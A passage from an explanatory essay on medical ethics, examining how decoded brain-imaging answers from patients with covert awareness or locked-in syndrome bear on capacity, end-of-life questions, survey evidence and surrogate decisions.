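The list also leaves out any issues the patient's answers would raise. If she said she was sad most days, doctors would want to treat a possible depression and start the questions again months later. If she said the reason was not pain, loneliness or her family, the team would still not know what it was, whereas in an ordinary conversation a doctor would ask her.

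### Raising the standard with the stakes

Peterson accepts weaker evidence of a patient's capacity to decide when a mistake would do little harm. He takes this from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that the required level of capacity should rise with the risk of the decision. If every decision had the same standard, it would either be too low to protect confused patients from serious harm or so high that people who couldn't weigh up brain surgery couldn't choose their own physiotherapist.

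Under this rule, the same patient, with the same understanding, could have enough capacity to say "yes" to a safe treatment for a deadly illness but too little to say "no", because accepting carries little risk and refusing may be fatal. Doctors would then respect only the answer they agreed with. Buchanan and Brock address this problem by treating a risky refusal as a reason to examine the patient's capacity more closely, without assuming that the patient lacks it.

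When patients answer through brain imaging, doctors can also misread the answer. Requiring more certainty about the answer when the stakes are high is easier to justify, because it doesn't demand greater mental ability from the patient. A decoding error about Sue and David would mean a few weeks of the less preferred plan, but an error about a feeding tube could kill someone who wanted to live.

But if doctors demand more certainty than any communication method can provide, a patient who wants to stop treatment may have to live for years in a condition they find unbearable. Delay is usually a less serious mistake than wrongly stopping treatment, because the team can ask again, but it still harms the patient.

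Answers about treatment, including whether the patient wants to live, are more believable if the patient has already answered questions about low-stakes preferences. Weekly choices between music and silence over months, for example, show how reliable the channel is and how stable the patient's wishes are. The patient also learns whether anyone acts on the answers, and may be more willing to keep making the effort if someone does.

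### Asking whether a patient wants to die

Owen asked Scott Routley whether he was in pain but did not ask whether he wanted to die. Mackenzie Graham, writing in Nautilus, thinks such questions cannot be asked for the foreseeable future. If Routley had answered "yes", nobody could have known whether he fully understood the question, what his reasons were or whether he meant it. A mental disorder or a passing emotion could have influenced his answer, and researchers could not ask enough questions in one session to find out. Graham's reasons fit Owen's own remark in 2012 that researchers first had to know what they would do with the answer.

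Asking can also do harm. A patient who says "I want to die" and sees nothing happen learns that the channel does not work for what matters most to them. Before asking, the team should at least be ready to look for treatable causes, such as pain or depression, and to return with more questions.

Surveys of locked-in people suggest that healthy people can misjudge what patients would answer. Bruno, Laureys and colleagues invited 168 members of the French association for locked-in syndrome to take part in a survey published in 2011. It asked them to rate their lives on a scale from the worst period they had ever had to the best period before the paralysis. Of the 65 who gave usable ratings, 47 were happy and 18 were unhappy. People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, which is a reason not to rush a decision soon after the injury.

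Only 7% of the respondents wished for euthanasia, but 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Many people who were content with their lives must therefore have wanted to limit their treatment, so doctors cannot infer whether a patient wants resuscitation from an answer about happiness.

The survey probably missed some of the unhappiest people, since nearly half of those invited did not reply and it could not include people who had already died. A locked-in person who needs a relative's help to fill in a questionnaire may also hesitate to say that life is miserable. The results may not apply to patients with covert awareness, who usually have more extensive brain damage and far less contact with other people.

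The 7% figure can still be used to illustrate how weak the evidence from one decoded answer would be. Suppose that 7% of patients want to die and that the channel is right 90% of the time. After one decoded "yes" to "Do you want to die?", the chance that the patient means it is 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.093), or about 40%, so the answer is probably an error. After two independent "yes" answers the chance rises to 86%, but about one in seven patients with two decoded "yes" answers would still want to live.

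### Answers as evidence for someone else's decision

When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides based on what the patient would have wanted or what is best for them now. A decoded answer can inform that decision without settling it. If a man repeatedly signals that he enjoys his daughter's visits, his wife can take this into account when doctors ask her about treating his pneumonia, even if he doesn't understand antibiotics.

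Joseph Fins and Nicholas Schiff took a similar position in 2010, when they considered using a scanner to ask a patient about resuscitation. They doubted that the answers could provide the "clear and convincing" evidence that informed consent might require, and thought the patient could give assent at most. Assent means agreeing to a decision for which someone else is responsible, as older children often do with their medical care. Peterson replies that only some American states require such strong evidence, and only for decisions at the end of life. That is a fair reply about physiotherapy, but it doesn't answer their point about resuscitation.

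Treating answers as evidence makes an occasional decoding error less dangerous, because the surrogate can also consider the patient's earlier statements and behavior. But a surrogate can also dismiss any answer they dislike as an error. To make this harder, the team could agree with the family beforehand on how many consistent answers would count, and have someone outside the family decode them. The surrogate would still make the decision but would have to explain why if they set the answers aside.

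Most decisions about life support come too early to consult the patient through brain imaging. According to Nautilus, 32% of patients with severe brain injuries die in hospital, and 70% of those deaths follow the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, often within days of the injury. By contrast, Scott Routley first answered a question in a scanner 12 years after his accident.
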